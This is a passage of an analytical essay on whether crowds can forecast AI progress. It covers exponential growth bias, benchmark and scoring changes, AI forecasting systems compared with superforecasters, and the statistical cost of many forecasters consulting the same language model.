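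Training compute has no equivalent law. It grows because companies spend more and chips get cheaper, so a board's decision or a shortage of electricity could change the trend. Growth can't continue at its current rate indefinitely. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and a dollar buys 1.35 times as much compute each year, spending on the largest run must grow about 3.3-fold a year. Metaculus settled its cost question for 2024 at $178 million, and from there spending would pass $1 trillion in 2032. Growth will presumably slow before then, but this calculation doesn't help someone making a forecast for 2028 predict when.

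Immunity slows an epidemic as it spreads, but better AI might speed up the research that produces the next model. Researchers disagree about how strong this effect will be, so two careful forecasters can look at the same graph and reach opposite conclusions about whether progress will speed up or slow down.

Benchmark scores at least have a ceiling, but the best score on MATH went from about 7 to 50 percent in one day, a jump that could not have been predicted from a smooth curve. Efficiency gains may also come in jumps, as researchers find new methods, and the available measurements are too rough to show whether the underlying rate is steady.

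### Underestimating compound growth

People tend to underestimate growth even when the rate is steady and known. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias and have studied it since the 1970s. ClearerThinking (2016), a website about reasoning, describes an informal study in which people estimated, without a calculator, what $60 becomes after 30 years at 10 percent a year. The crowd's estimate was below the correct answer of about $1,047. Adding $6 each year, without compounding, would give only $240.

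*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) reports a March 2020 experiment with 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering. The researchers asked them to estimate, without calculators, how many infections a country with 974 would have after 30 days. They told some students that cases would grow by 26 percent a day and others that cases would double every three days, which is nearly the same rate. The correct answer is about one million.

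| Description of growth | Median answer | Share of answers too low |
|---|---|---|
| 26 percent a day | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every three days | 256,000 | 67% |

Adding 26 percent of the original 974 cases each day would give about 8,600. The students' median of 15,000 was much closer to this straight-line figure than to the true one, even though they knew about the bias.

Averaging doesn't remove an error like this. When 90 percent of answers are too low, the median is too low however many people answer, and here it was too low by a factor of 67. A mean might come closer if a few people guessed many millions, but only because their overestimates happened to offset the low answers. Asking experts may not fix the error either, since *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a review of this research, notes that the bias appears even among people with advanced training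 in mathematics.

Changing the question worked better. When Schonger and Sele asked other students how long it would take to reach one million cases, the median answer was 30 days, which was correct.

Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) also reduced the bias in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*. They first asked Americans to guess the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. The averaged guesses formed nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth by 45.7 percent. Official counts were public throughout, so publishing data isn't enough if people don't look at it. In another of their studies, all participants learned that cases were doubling every three days and forecast the total 15 days ahead. Those who worked out the total in three-day steps gave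 final estimates 173 percent higher than those who estimated it directly.

This bias doesn't explain some of the low forecasts of AI progress well. Unlike the students, who knew the growth rate but compounded it incorrectly, Metaculus' Pro Forecasters compounded their expected growth in training compute roughly correctly but used the wrong rate, so better arithmetic wouldn't have helped them. A crowd that couldn't imagine exponential growth also wouldn't have overestimated the performance of the fastest supercomputer.

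Asking for dates may not help with AI either. The public in LEAP nearly matched the experts when forecasting task length at the end of 2026, but not when forecasting the date for eight-hour tasks. Unlike the Swiss students, LEAP's respondents had to judge the growth rate themselves, so asking for a date couldn't correct a belief that progress would slow. An organiser could separate errors about the growth rate from errors in calculating its effect by asking people what rate they expect and then calculating the forecast for them.

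### Targets that change

Agencies count COVID-19 deaths the same way throughout a forecasting tournament. They sometimes correct their figures, but a question's meaning rarely changes before it resolves.

The maintainers of the OSWorld benchmark changed most of its tasks within a single year, while the AI Digest's forecasts were open. Compute has a more stable unit, the operation, but researchers revise their estimates of how many operations a model used. Efficiency is the hardest of the three to track consistently, because the gain depends on which task researchers choose, and they may stop measuring it.

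The same problem affects measures of forecasting. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum analysis of the ForecastBench leaderboard, shows that the superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026. They had made all their forecasts on one day in July 2024, so their forecasts can't have got worse. ForecastBench adjusts each score for the difficulty of the questions, adds a constant equal to the average difficulty of the whole pool, and converts the result to a scale that ends at 100. As the pool grew harder, the constant rose by 37 percent, which lowered the published score. Anyone comparing an AI system's August score with the superforecasters' April score would have mistaken the effect of this constant for a change in skill.

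### Sources the forecasters share

Epidemic crowds were only partly independent, since some could consult published models. AI forecasters probably share more of their sources. They tend to read the same few newsletters and use graphs from the same few organisations, and both Metaculus crowds may have taken their growth rate for compute from a single paper.

Language models are another shared source. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. How much they should rely on it depends partly on how good its forecasts are, which is disputed.

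### Whether AI systems match superforecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, uses several language models and searches for recent news. For the first time, an AI system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. AI systems had caught up with superforecasters in May on ForecastBench's other questions, which come from data series such as share prices.

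The test for a difference in accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so a gap of that size would be unsurprising if the two were equally accurate. The institute warned that the superforecasters had last forecast in 2024 and had not answered most of the questions the AI systems did, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

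Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected the same month in *Not So Fast* that the institute had compared improving machines with a two-year-old snapshot of human performance. Those superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are a large part of their usual method. This is a fair objection to the claim that AI matches superforecasters at their best, but it doesn't show that the superforecasters would have won under better conditions.

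Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for each market question. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. The benchmark's researchers had already reported this finding. But GPT-4.5 isn't among the systems in the parity claim, and the superforecasters saw market prices too. One of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

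Dominus therefore compared 527 sets of forecasts with the price. Of these, 442 scored significantly worse than submitting the price alone would have. None was demonstrably better after a correction for the 527 tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

| Forecasts on ForecastBench's market questions | Score |
|---|---|
| Saying 50 percent every time | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
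| ForecastBench's own AI models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price itself | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

For the basic models, almost all the apparent skill came from the market price. A model with a good score may therefore not be able to forecast the largest training run of 2028, for which there may be no active market. Cassi's system may be different, but nobody outside the company has tested it with and without the price.

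Metaculus's comparison avoids several of these problems. Ten Pro Forecasters and the bots answer the same questions in the same season, and Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots. It then compares the Pros' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. The score is 100 times the difference between their log scores, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bots' score against the Pros |
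|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the bots give 60 percent to an event that happens, a score of −20 means the Pros gave it about 73 percent, while a score of −1.25 means they gave it just under 61 percent. For the 99 questions in the spring season, Metaculus reports a 95 percent interval of −4.87 to 2.37, so either the bots or the Pros could have been better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer.

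These results made part of Good Judgment's case out of date. In July it cited Metaculus' finding that the Pros had won every season "by a large margin", but Wilson's analysis of the spring season, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, came out on 2 September. Three days later an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One tournament involves a lot of luck, and Pros still took the top four places in the summer season's individual rankings.

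The best AI systems and the best human forecasters probably perform similarly on questions that resolve within a few months, but this is weaker evidence of how they compare on longer-term or more unusual questions. Conditional questions ask what would happen if some other event occurred. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Many questions about compute are conditional in practice, because the answer depends on whether investment continues.

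### If everyone consults the same model

If forecasters all consult the same accurate language model, each forecaster can become more accurate while their average forecast becomes less accurate. Suppose 100 people's errors each have variance s² and any two have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of their average error is then 0.109s². Each person then moves halfway to the model's forecast. The model is as accurate as a typical person, and its error is independent of theirs. Each person's error variance falls to 0.5s², but the variance of their average error rises to about 0.277s².

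Each person's new error is half their own error plus half the model's, so its variance is (¼ + ¼)s², or 0.5s². Everyone's expected squared error has halved. But in the average, only the people's own errors partly cancel. The model's error is the same in every forecast and survives in full:

¼ × 0.109s² + ¼ × s² = 0.277s².

The crowd's expected squared error is now about two and a half times what it was, and the correlation between any two people's errors has risen from 0.1 to 0.55. Although each person is more accurate than before, the 100 people together are less accurate than two independent forecasters with the same individual accuracy would be.

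In this example, consulting the model makes the crowd more accurate if the model's error variance is less than about a third of a typical person's. The organiser could also ask people to forecast before they consult the model, then add the model's forecast to the average as one more forecast. This would keep most of the benefit of both the independent forecasts and the model, but only if people don't look at the model first.

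None of these studies measured how strongly different models' errors correlate. On Metaculus in spring 2026, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros and teams of two to ten scored about −2, so adding a few bots helped a little and adding more didn't help further. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Highly correlated errors could produce this pattern, but so could the lower quality of the extra bots. Many developers build on the same few language models, and one added xAI's Grok to his system because its errors seemed less like the other models'.

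Relying on the same language models could be a particular problem for forecasters answering questions about AI. A model's training text ends at some date, so unless it looks up newer results, it may treat last year's scores as current. Everyone who relied on it would then start from scores that are too low. Forecasters of weekly cases are less exposed to this error because their charts show the latest count.

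### Informed outsiders and insiders

The best argument for an outside crowd is that AI trends are regular enough over a year or so for informed people to extend them. The AI Digest's respondents beat a forecast of no change on all five benchmarks. For training compute, extending one of the trends published by 2022 would have come close to the 2025 figure. More broadly, *The knowability of the future*, a study of about a million resolved prediction-market contracts in twelve subject areas, found that events happened about as often as the prices implied, which is evidence that crowds can judge how confident to be.

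A trend looks regular in hindsight, when we know which one continued. In 2022, forecasters had to choose among several published doubling times for compute, and the crowds chose badly. Market prices can be well calibrated across a million contracts on elections, sport and finance and still be wrong about a few questions on AI compute, which all depend on the same burst of investment. The case for trusting crowds is strongest for benchmarks with a visible score and a deadline within a year, but even there the crowd's Cybench forecast was off by 20 points.

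One argument for relying on insiders is that AI developers keep some training runs secret. Suppose the largest run is already four times as large as the public knows, and a thousand outsiders also make independent errors, typically of a factor of three. Averaging the logarithms of their forecasts reduces the random error to about 3.5 percent, but the average is still too low by a factor of four. One employee who has seen the run could correct that error. Metaculus forecasters were in roughly the outsiders' position with GPT-4 in October 2022.

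However, an employee knows about only one company, which gives them just a reliable minimum for the largest run at any company. Inside knowledge also helps less with longer forecasts. Over three years, assuming a doubling time of six months rather than ten changes the forecast by a factor of about five, more than the secret in this example does, and an employee may have no better idea than anyone else which is right. Someone who has seen the company's spending plans would keep an advantage for longer, but is probably obliged not to share them.

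Expert surveys include few insiders, so LEAP's expert median is mostly an outsiders' forecast too. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says that AI experts, including many safety advocates, have outperformed superforecasters on the course of AI, and the XPT's benchmark results are consistent with this. But the XPT's experts may have just noticed Minerva's published MATH score, as any outsider who follows the field closely could. Secret information may matter more for forecasting the size of a training run than for forecasting a benchmark score that developers are eager to announce.

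### The conditions side by side

The marks below are judgements. "Epidemics" means diseases with regular public counts; new outbreaks would get worse marks for data and dynamics. The marks for independence are the least certain, because nobody has measured how far forecasters' errors on AI questions correlate. Benchmarks get the better mark for independence because two crowds that forecast the same MMLU score in 2022 reached clearly different answers, while forecasts of compute and efficiency relied on a few published growth rates.

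| Condition | Epidemics | Training compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent feedback | Met | Not met | Not met | Partly met |
| Public, current data | Met | Not met | Not met | Partly met |
| Stable dynamics | Partly met | Partly met | Not met | Partly met |
| Stable target | Met | Partly met | Not met | Not met |
| Independent errors | Partly met | Not met | Not met | Partly met |
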